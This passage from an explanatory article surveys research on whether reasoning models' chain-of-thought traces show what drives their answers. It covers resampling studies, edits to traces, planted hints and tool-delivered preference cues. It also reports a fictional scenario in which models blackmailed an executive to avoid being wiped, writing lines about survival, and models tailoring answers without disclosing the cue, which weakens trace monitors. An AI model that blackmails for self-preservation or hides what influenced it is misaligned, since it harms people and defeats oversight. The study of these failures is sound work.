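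The team also used the same rollouts to measure how much keeping a sentence raises the probability that a given later sentence, or a close paraphrase, will appear. In one problem, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39, which is direct evidence that a written plan affects what follows.

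The trace nevertheless ended with a wrong answer. The model counted 48 fours in the units place, when there are 49, which gave a difference of 89 instead of 90. The next sentence in the trace, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", raised the probability of several later checks by about 0.25 to 0.32, but those checks didn't fix the miscount. The influence scores alone would not show that the plan was sound and the error was in its execution.

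### Two checks using attention

Attention lets a network use earlier tokens while it processes the current one. It is divided among units called heads, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 of them. Bogdan and colleagues looked for what they called "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences about planning, uncertainty and self-checking, and little to calculations.

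Across 20 traces, a sentence's attention score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling data, and the correlation was positive in 18 of them. Attention doesn't prove influence, so the team also disabled attention heads. Disabling 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, lowered it to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than most heads, although the difference was much smaller when the team disabled 256.

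The other check is the attention-blocking measure that Lee and colleagues compared with their graphs' edges. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. That is fair, but a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The result supports the idea that some sentences matter more than others, but it isn't strong enough for either attention measure to replace resampling. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

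*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) repeated the attention analysis on another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Gemini 3 labelling the sentences. Many high-scoring sentences were again about planning or self-reflection, but the analysis didn't test whether those sentences changed the answer.

### From 20 bits to 19

In one resampled trace from the study, the model has to work out how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and a number isn't normally written with a zero at the start.

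R1-Distill-Qwen-14B starts with the shortcut. It reaches an answer of 20 bits by sentence 8 and confirms it by sentence 11. The share of rollouts that end in the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 is a proposal to convert the number to decimal and then find how many bits that value needs. The share of right answers jumps there, and sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

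What follows is mostly arithmetic. The decimal value is

6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430

The number lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it has 19 bits. The model reaches 19 in sentence 41, writes that this conflicts with the earlier 20, repeats the conversion and eventually suggests that the leading zero explains the difference. The rollouts do not all end in 19 until after sentence 73.

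Forced answering misses the turning point at sentence 13 because the model has not yet done any of the arithmetic that leads to 19. Resampling detects it because most rollouts from that sentence go on to do the arithmetic. The calculations are necessary, but the choice of method had already made them likely.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model produced in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, and in both the model proposed converting the number, once explicitly to decimal. In one of the three that failed, the model noted that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary. That fact solves the problem, and a person reading the trace might well have picked that sentence as the breakthrough.

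Planning and execution are unusually easy to tell apart in this case. The shortcut was a bad plan carried out correctly, since 5 × 4 is 20, and sentence 13 replaced it with a good plan. In the round-table problem, resampling could show which sentence made the answer 240 more likely, but not whether to call that sentence a bad plan or an execution error.

### When the model puts a deleted idea back

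Sentence 13 might have had a smaller effect if the model had been likely to produce the decimal conversion later anyway. The filter removes only immediate paraphrases, not those that come ten sentences later. Macar and colleagues address this in *Thought Branches* (ICLR 2026) with a measure called resilience. They resample a sentence, check the new text for its idea, resample again where the idea reappears, and count the rounds until it no longer does. A stricter version of counterfactual importance then uses only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

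They tested this in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reading a company's emails learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant at 5 pm. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models, including R1-0528, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Some traces contained sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the model's behaviour.

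Those sentences mattered very little. Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance under the stricter measure was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences planning the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. The original measure had given all the categories similar scores.

However, choosing rollouts by what happens later makes the comparison less like a randomised trial. A trace in which the model never again considers threatening the executive will seldom end in blackmail, so planning sentences are almost certain to score highly. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain by this selection effect. The model could still have a motive that it never writes down, and Macar and colleagues present the result as suggestive, not definitive.

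Their other experiment is about how to change a plan. Earlier researchers often wrote a sentence themselves and inserted it into the trace. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written it at that point. For an on-policy edit, they sample many continuations from the model and pick one with the desired meaning, such as doubt about the current approach.

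In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model carried out the threat or disclosure. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the behaviour entirely. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of off-policy sentences had no visible effect on the next few words, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that the model treats an off-policy sentence as irrelevant or as a mistake to correct. R1's plan may therefore have mattered even if editing it leaves the answer unchanged.

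The results were different on MATH problems, where only 9.2% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the following text, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues think a mathematical correction may depend less on its context than a remark about strategy does. Handwritten edits may therefore be less misleading for maths than for decisions.

Some influences are spread across a whole trace. The team gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved longer and longer parts of each to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more of the trace. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A search for one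 decisive sentence would miss this kind of gradual bias.

### Importance as a change in the odds

KL divergence has no sign. In the earlier example, swapping the right and wrong answers would turn a helpful sentence into a harmful one, but its importance would still be 0.75. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure instead, a step-by-step version of the advantage that GRPO calculates for whole outputs:

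A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that a rollout from the trace so far, s, ends in a chosen answer, which can be the correct answer or the one the original trace gave. Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model adds step a. In the example, the sentence raises the share of rollouts ending in 19 from 60% to 90%, so its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is +0.3. If the other answer were the chosen one, the advantage would be −0.3.

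Estimating this for every step takes many rollouts. Du and colleagues sampled 50 at each step, which is enough to reliably detect a difference between two adjacent steps only if it is about 0.28 or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step. By the same formula, the 100 rollouts in *Thought Anchors* can detect a difference of about 0.2, so its averages for whole categories are more trustworthy than its scores for most individual sentences.

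To get more from the same data, Du and colleagues assume that V stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. A changepoint algorithm finds the jumps by pooling the rollouts on either side, so a level stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They call a step "consequential" if it moves the probability by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence, and the jump can be located at that step. When they split the rollouts in half, 97–99% of the consequential steps found in one half replicated in the other, compared with 10–36% of steps flagged by testing each step separately. However, the method can mistake a gradual change for a jump. In simulations, it assigned a steady rise over five steps to a single step 81% of the time.

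The team applied this to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran all three with reasoning mode off, and only the smallest with it on as well. To save computation, they left out its traces of more than 600 steps, almost a fifth of the total. Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in the main test set for the smallest model with reasoning off and a smaller share with reasoning on.

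The steps that change the answer can also be hard to recognise. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this sentence didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues tested how well other language models could find consequential steps by reading the text. They used Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters as judges and trained some of them for the task. The best untrained judge scored 0.065, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.02 and measurement noise limits a perfect judge to about 0.6. Training helped mainly with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in responses that ended wrong, but only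 8–16% in responses that ended right. Some of that gap may exist because wrong responses often contain a consequential step that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

The researchers conclude that the text contains only part of the information about which steps matter. Stronger judges might do better, although larger trained models scored little higher than small ones. A more basic obstacle is that a step's advantage depends on what the model would have written instead, which isn't in the trace. Someone who fully understood the 66666 solution still couldn't know how often the model would have tried the decimal conversion without sentence 13. A judge can therefore understand the argument and still fail to find the consequential steps.

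### Whether the problem was solved before the response began

Du and colleagues call a response "high throughout" if rollouts from every step are confidently more likely than not to reach the right answer. The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% when they turned on reasoning in the smallest model, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models with reasoning off. They infer that reasoning and scale help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

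The data don't show this, because a rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning the model goes on to write. V at the start is therefore the model's accuracy on that problem. If a model always needs 5,000 tokens of work to solve a problem and succeeds in 90% of attempts, V is 0.9 before it writes anything. A more accurate model will start with a high V more often, whether it knows the answer in advance or works it out reliably every time.

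The running-sum test described earlier shows the difference. R1 could handle lists of more than 100 numbers, so V for a list of 50 would be high from the first token. But the related DeepSeek-V3 failed with four numbers when it didn't write out its reasoning, so R1 is very unlikely to have had the total before it began writing. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step can have no advantage, because the model would have produced it, or an equivalent, in almost every rollout.

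The result supports a weaker claim, that in many successful responses no single step saved the model from a wrong answer, because most of the paths it could have taken led to the right one. Leaving out the longest traces may also have inflated the 61%, if those traces came mostly from problems that were hard for the model. To show that the model had solved a problem in advance, researchers would need to force an answer at the start or find it in the activations.

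### Disagreement over which sentences matter

A small replication reached a different conclusion from *Thought Anchors* about planning. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz spent five days in 2026 applying the method to 92 fictional criminal cases written by Claude, asking the model to decide between "guilty" and "innocent". Most of the analysis covered 18 cases in which the verdict was split across repeated runs. In R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with 100 rollouts, most of the influential sentences recalled facts of the case.

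| Study | Reasoning model | Task | Measure | Most influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH problems | Forced answers | Calculation |
| Bogdan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH problems | Counterfactual importance | Planning, uncertainty |
| Macar and colleagues | R1-0528 and three others | Blackmail scenario | Importance when the idea never returns | Planning |
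| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Competition and school maths | Share of consequential steps in correct responses | Calculation, uncertainty |
| JeaniceK and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Invented court cases | Resampling | Fact retrieval |

The results disagree partly because the studies use different measures. Bogdan and colleagues average the effect across all sentences in a category, whereas Du and colleagues count how often a step passes a threshold. Du and colleagues also split traces at blank lines instead of between sentences.

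The task probably matters too. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that legal judgement depends more on combining many facts than on following a strict sequence of steps. The labels may also hide a similarity between law and maths. In an ambiguous case, choosing which fact to bring up next can influence the verdict much as choosing a method influences a maths solution, but the labelling scheme would count that choice as fact retrieval.

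JeaniceK and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.23 between attention and importance. They called it weak, although the correlations in *Thought Anchors* are about the same size. Different measures picked out mostly different sentences, but the team had used different models for some of the measures. Forced verdicts from R1-Distill-Llama-8B sometimes changed sides late in the trace, whereas Scalena and colleagues often found that models committed early. The late changes may have occurred because these cases were so evenly balanced.

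*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports an attempt to sort steps by function. The researchers deleted, paraphrased or replaced single steps, but the effects revealed no useful categories. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps when an important one was missing.

The most consistent result in mathematics is that expressions of doubt and changes of direction affect the answer. The evidence that planning sentences also affect it is good for two distilled models on ten problems, but it doesn't justify a general rule about R1.

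### The cost of resampling

Resampling uses far more computation than writing the original trace. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The rollouts that keep one sentence are also the rollouts that replace the next, so each position needs only one set of 100, or 14,400 rollouts per trace. A rollout generates only the rest of the trace, which is about half of it on average. If the new endings are about as long as the original, the total is

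144 × 100 × (4,208 / 2) ≈ 30 million tokens

For the study's 20 traces, that comes to about 600 million.

The number of tokens needed also rises with the square of the trace's length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many sentences to test and twice as much text to regenerate from each. A 6,000-token trace would need about 62 million tokens, and a 12,000-token trace about 250 million. Measuring resilience requires further rounds of resampling. Forced answering needs far fewer tokens. At ten tokens per answer, 100 answers after each sentence would take about 144,000 tokens, if the software reuses the activations it has already computed for the trace.

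Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation resampling takes to be its main limitation, and think it is better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. They suggest concentrating the rollouts on the most promising positions. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, they also tried spreading the rollouts across many traces. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences together.

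Resampling separated sentences that changed the decision from sentences that only stated it. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a rejection but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. These effects are averages for a kind of sentence across many traces, so they can't identify the decisive step in any one trace.

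## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Resampling shows which sentences in a trace shift the answer. To use the trace as evidence about the model, a reader also needs to know whether the answer would have changed if the reasoning as a whole had been different (dependence), and whether whatever influenced the answer appears anywhere in the trace (disclosure).

A trace can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a hint that a professor favours option C, and the model picks C because of the hint. Its trace might argue for C on the merits without mentioning the professor. If the model also picks C when researchers supply that trace without the hint, the answer depends on the trace, but the trace omits the influence. Macar and colleagues saw this pattern when they moved traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to prompts without the hint. In another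 trace, the model might write that the professor is probably right. If it still picks C after researchers blank out that trace, the trace discloses the influence, but the answer doesn't depend on the trace.

### Editing a trace and letting the model continue

To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers usually change part of a trace, have the model continue from there and check the final answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) covers about 2.9 million such continuations from nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including several R1 distillations but not R1 itself.

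The researchers used 600 olympiad maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

- **Harmless:** a correct step written by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- **Noise:** random characters scattered through the last step, or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph in its place.
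- **Misleading:** a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about another topic.

Each model continued each of its edited traces eight times and counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

In one problem, the task is to find a two-digit number N such that writing a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times N. The equation is 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation. After a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, it wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to the problem.

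Most of the models recovered from edits to their reasoning traces almost every time. Edits near the start did more damage, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered least often. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences.

These expressions of doubt seem to help. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" immediately after an edit. When the edit was an unrelated opening at the 10% mark, the added word raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points. For the other kinds of edit, the gain was about three points or less.

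Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it kept the content of the reasoning. The paraphrases removed about half of the expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. In three of the R1 distillations, the traces also became about 60% shorter. The answer therefore depended on how the trace was written as well as on its argument.

Robustness depended even more on which model finished the trace. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the robustness threshold on 65.3% of its own edited traces, while the stronger QwQ-32B reached it on 97.1% when it took over those traces. The smaller model reached it on 67.1% of traces that QwQ-32B had started.

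All these results come from problems that even the smallest model could solve. Such problems give a larger model its best chance of detecting an error, but also of reaching the answer without using the trace.

### Ignored or repaired

When an edit to a reasoning step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the edited step, or it may have detected the error and corrected it. A model that corrects the error must be using the text, but if it ignores the step, some of the written reasoning has no effect on the answer.

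A phrase like "Wait, no" signals a repair, but models can also repair errors silently. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a triangle whose longest side is 13. A model might calculate that side as 16 in its trace and then, without comment, use 13 to work out the perimeter. The answer is right, but the text doesn't show whether the model replaced the 16 or never used it.

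Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to measure how often a model silently bypasses an error in its reasoning, openly corrects it, or propagates it to a wrong final answer. They changed one step of a correct solution, for example by altering a number or confidently asserting a wrong option, then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. A language model classified the results. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, 45.3% were silent bypass, 26.9% were open self-correction and 27.8% were error propagation.

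The line between bypass and self-correction depended on the judge's instructions. Among Gemma's continuations that ended in the right answer, the share labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, but their consensus matched the study's labels on only 76.0%. In most of the mismatches, the study had labelled the continuation a self-correction, but neither person saw a correction.

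Jia and Mu base their main result on whether the final answer is wrong, which is a much clearer question. They used school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH).

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before editing (%) | Wrong after an edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
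| Gemma-2-9B | BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 40.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BBH | 40.1 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52.4 | 2.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BBH | 20.2 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the benchmarks that were harder for them. The same was true within MMLU, where every question has the same format. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts. Changing numbers or operators led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, but changing numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BBH.

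In Jia and Mu's regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for only 0.8%. The kind of edit can still matter a lot on a particular task. On multistep arithmetic, edits to the wording led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time.

Scoring errors exaggerate the trend somewhat. In a random sample, Gemma's rate of error propagation on BBH was 24% according to the human labels, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. The 24% rate was still higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

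R1-Distill-Qwen-7B didn't show the same pattern as the other models. It rarely followed errors, and less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, although GSM8K was harder for it. Jia and Mu call this a contrast instead of a replication, and suggest that R1's training produced a strong habit of checking. But they edited the solution after the second think tag, not the trace. If the original trace was still in the model's context, the model could have taken the correct result from it. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether R1-style models depend on their traces.

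### A task that needs the written steps

An edit is easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what each possible response would look like. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026), a model tracks four letters as they swap places among four boxes and writes down the full arrangement after each swap. If the boxes hold A, B, C, D, swapping the contents of boxes 1 and 2 gives B, A, C, D. Swapping the contents of boxes 2 and 3 then gives B, C, A, D.

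Suppose an edit changes the first result to D, A, C, B. A model that follows the edit will finish with D, C, A, B, and a model that repairs it will finish with B, C, A, D. A random guess among the 24 possible arrangements is right about 4% of the time.

Xin tested 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on 1,800 problems of 2 to 24 swaps. Without writing the steps, even the capable models did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps. With written steps, the standard version of Qwen3-14B answered 99.7% of the 24-swap problems correctly. The models needed the written steps because they could not do this task in their activations alone.

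The two smallest Qwen3 models followed the edited step in 16% and 18% of cases, and the two largest in 97% and almost 100%. No model repaired more than 6% of the edits. Part of the increase with model size reflects skill, because a model that can't track swaps can't follow an edit correctly either. Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of the unedited steps. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit, the rate still rose from 39–44% in the smallest Qwen3 models to 97–100% in the largest.

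Xin's larger models followed edits more, while von Recum and colleagues' larger models resisted them better. The tasks probably explain the difference. An invented fact or a paragraph about slavery creates a conflict with the problem that a good reader can notice, whereas a wrong arrangement of boxes looks normal, and a model can detect it only by redoing the previous swap. Xin's prompts also included worked examples in a fixed format that left no room for corrections, and the Qwen3 models had their reasoning mode off. R1 was not among the models tested. It often rechecks its work, so it might repair many of these edits.

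The edits in both studies were also off-policy, so Macar and colleagues' criticism of handwritten sentences applies here too. But Xin's result is hard to dismiss as a reaction to strange text, because the larger models correctly applied each later swap to the false arrangement.

### Planted cues

To test whether a reasoning trace includes what influenced the answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They select the cases where adding the cue switches the answer to the suggested one, then check whether the trace mentions the cue. In those cases the cue presumably affected the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause.

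Barez and colleagues cite two such tests of R1 from 2025. In one, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, R1 acknowledged the cue about 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 25%. In the other, James Chua and Owain Evans found rates of 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The tests used different cues, so neither figure is a general rate for R1. The results suggest that reasoning models acknowledge cues more often than ordinary models but still often leave them out.

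Newer models often work as agents that read emails, files and other material through software tools, and a cue can arrive through any of these. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) introduce the FACE-Eval evaluation to test this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They ran it on 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro but not R1.

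The cues suggest what the user prefers. There are five pairs of preferences, such as liberal or conservative and expert or novice, with 20 scenarios for each pair. Each cue comes from one of five sources (a profile, emails, Slack messages, notes or browser history) and is delivered in one of five ways. That makes 5 × 2 × 20 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 samples, plus another 100 with no cue.

The cue varies mainly in where it appears and whether it is explicit. It can appear in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. An explicit cue is a short summary of the preference, while an implicit cue is raw material from which the model has to infer the preference. The researchers used the same text in both places to isolate the effect of its location and the formatting around it.

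In one scenario, a user in Greene County, Ohio, plans to speak at a meeting about a grant to resettle 200 Afghan refugees and asks which arguments to mention. A tool call returns some of the user's old messages. In them, the user asks about volunteering with refugees, mentions an article about refugees who started businesses in Cleveland, and is angry that the United States abandoned its Afghan allies.

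OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote in its trace that it should "be balanced", then produced a one-sided guide to arguing for the grant. It didn't mention the old messages or the user's views in the trace, but it did plan to use "evidence from other places like Cleveland", a city that appears in the old messages and not in the question. The retrieved messages seem to have influenced the trace, but someone who read only the trace would not know where the idea came from.

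### How often the decision goes unrecorded

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a trace mentioned the cue at all. FACE-Eval sets a stricter standard, since a trace can mention a preference in passing and never record a decision to act on it. It uses three rates:

- **Cue-following rate (CFR):** the share of answers that take the preferred side.
- **Verbalised commitment rate (VCR):** among those answers, the share whose trace states a decision to tailor the response to the preference.
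- **Unverbalised adoption rate (UAR):** the share of all answers that take the preferred side without such a statement in the trace, or CFR × (1 − VCR).

When implicit cues arrived through tools, the CFR was 0.43 across the 15 models. If the VCR were 0.40, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the UAR would be

0.43 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of the answers would then follow the preference with no record of the decision. DeepSeek V4 Pro's actual UAR in this condition was 0.247 at the lower of its two reasoning-effort settings.

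All 15 models had a lower VCR for implicit cues than for explicit ones, and a lower VCR for cues from tools than for the same cues in the user's message. The VCR gap between user messages and tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for Olmo 3.1-32B. However, Olmo rarely followed cues from tools, so its UAR for those cues stayed low. Every model had a higher UAR for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, with a gap of 0.03 to 0.21 across models and 0.17 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

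Difficulty in reading the implicit cues doesn't seem to be the main reason. Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models which preference each cue showed, and each model identified it more than 80% of the time. Among cues that the models had rated as equally clear, explicit cues still had a VCR about 0.13 to 0.14 higher than implicit ones.

Part of the drop in VCR could come from coincidence. An answer counts as following the cue if it takes the side the cue favors, even if the model would have taken that side anyway. The researchers left out cases where the model's answer without the cue was already firm, but one comparison answer can't rule out coincidence. In coincidental matches, the cue had no influence that the trace could disclose. These matches would make up a larger share of the answers counted as following the cue when the cue has less effect, and the CFR was lowest for implicit cues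 from tools.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, gave mixed results. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in UAR between cues from tools and cues from user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the two DeepSeek models and GLM 5.2, the gap narrowed because disclosure of cues from tools improved. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because the models left more of their adoption of cues from user messages unrecorded. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference.

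The researchers also measured how much the trace helps a monitor, a second model that tries to detect when an answer has been tailored. They scored the monitor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen tailored answer above a randomly chosen untailored one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the full transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the trace added 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, but had no detectable benefit when the cue came from a tool, the condition that most resembles an agent at work.

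Claude Haiku 4.5 classified which traces recorded a commitment. Using GPT-5.6-Luna as a second judge produced a higher VCR for every model, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the VCR values themselves. The tests used a single tool call that the researchers had written in advance, so the results may not apply to longer agent tasks.

### Whether to read traces as reasoning

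Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that results like these are a reason to stop treating traces as reasoning. They accept that the traces improve accuracy, but deny that users can rely on them to show how the model reached its answer.

Their main evidence comes from small models they trained to find paths through mazes. The training traces were records from A*, a standard search algorithm with exact rules, so a program could check every trace the models wrote. A trace's validity was only loosely related to whether the path was right. The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different one. These models were at least as accurate as the first ones. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped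 traces. Further training with GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, raised accuracy without necessarily making the traces more valid.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace may be a learned addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a person. They also report an experiment in which people saw answers they couldn't check. Adding a trace made people trust the answers more, even when the answers were wrong.

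The maze results show that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, but they don't show that R1's traces are meaningless, because R1 started from a model that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. In the box-swap experiment, an edit changed what a step meant without changing the text's length, and the larger models' answers changed accordingly. These results count against the claim that traces are meaningless in general. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their objection to what users can learn from reading a trace. They exempt research into how the text helps the model, and give *Thought Anchors* as an example.

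Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses about where reasoning takes place. It could happen mainly in the written text, mainly in the model's activations, or in neither, with the answer depending mainly on the extra computation from generating more tokens. If the text matters most, changing a relevant step should change the answer. If computation matters most, meaningless filler of the same length should work nearly as well, and in some experiments it has. If activations matter most, a model may settle on an answer before writing it, and changing the activations should alter its reasoning.

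Wang favours activations only as a "default working hypothesis" and allows that the text can matter most when a task requires explicit intermediate steps. Box swapping seems to be such a task. The hypotheses also overlap, because a model computes its activations from the text and then uses them to write more text. In the box task, the model has to carry the arrangement through the written steps, but it still computes each swap in its activations.

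### Can a trace be faithful if it leaves out the cue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that planted-cue tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A short text can't report everything a network does at once, so a trace that omits the cue may still describe reasoning the model used.

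To support this, they ran other tests on traces that had failed the planted-cue test. One test replaced the whole trace with "..." and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed for up to 60% of the traces in three small models, and for up to 72% in two larger ones, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The rate varied widely with the type of cue.

A more direct test separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the answer that the cue suggests:

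direct effect = p(question with cue, original trace) − p(question without cue, original trace)

indirect effect = p(question without cue, trace written with the cue) − p(question without cue, original trace)

Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the cue nor its trace, 0.30 with the cue and the original trace, and 0.45 with only the trace written under the cue's influence. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35, so the cue influences the answer more through the trace than directly. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero in all three small models when the cue was a professor's opinion. The traces didn't mention the cue, but they helped produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterward. Results for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode were mixed. When the cue was hidden in metadata, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the traces made the suggested answer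 less likely.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. With the professor cue, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. For less obvious cues, more samples made little difference. The measure also rises with k whenever some traces mention the cue, even if few do. If only 10% of traces mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81. But a user normally sees one trace, and in this example nine out of ten would not mention the cue.

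The model used to judge whether traces mentioned the cue also detected only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only traces that contained no words from the cue, and reached the same conclusions.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful trace doesn't have to report every computation, but they require it to include the factors that mattered most, and a cue that flips the answer is clearly one of them. They accept that planted-cue tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. If faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what led to the answer, a trace can be faithful about the argument for answer C but not about why the model chose it.

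For checking a calculation, it may be enough that the answer depends on the written steps. But DeepSeek's risk policy requires finding out what a model was aiming at, and for that the trace must also include the influences on the model's choice.

### Why hard tasks may be different

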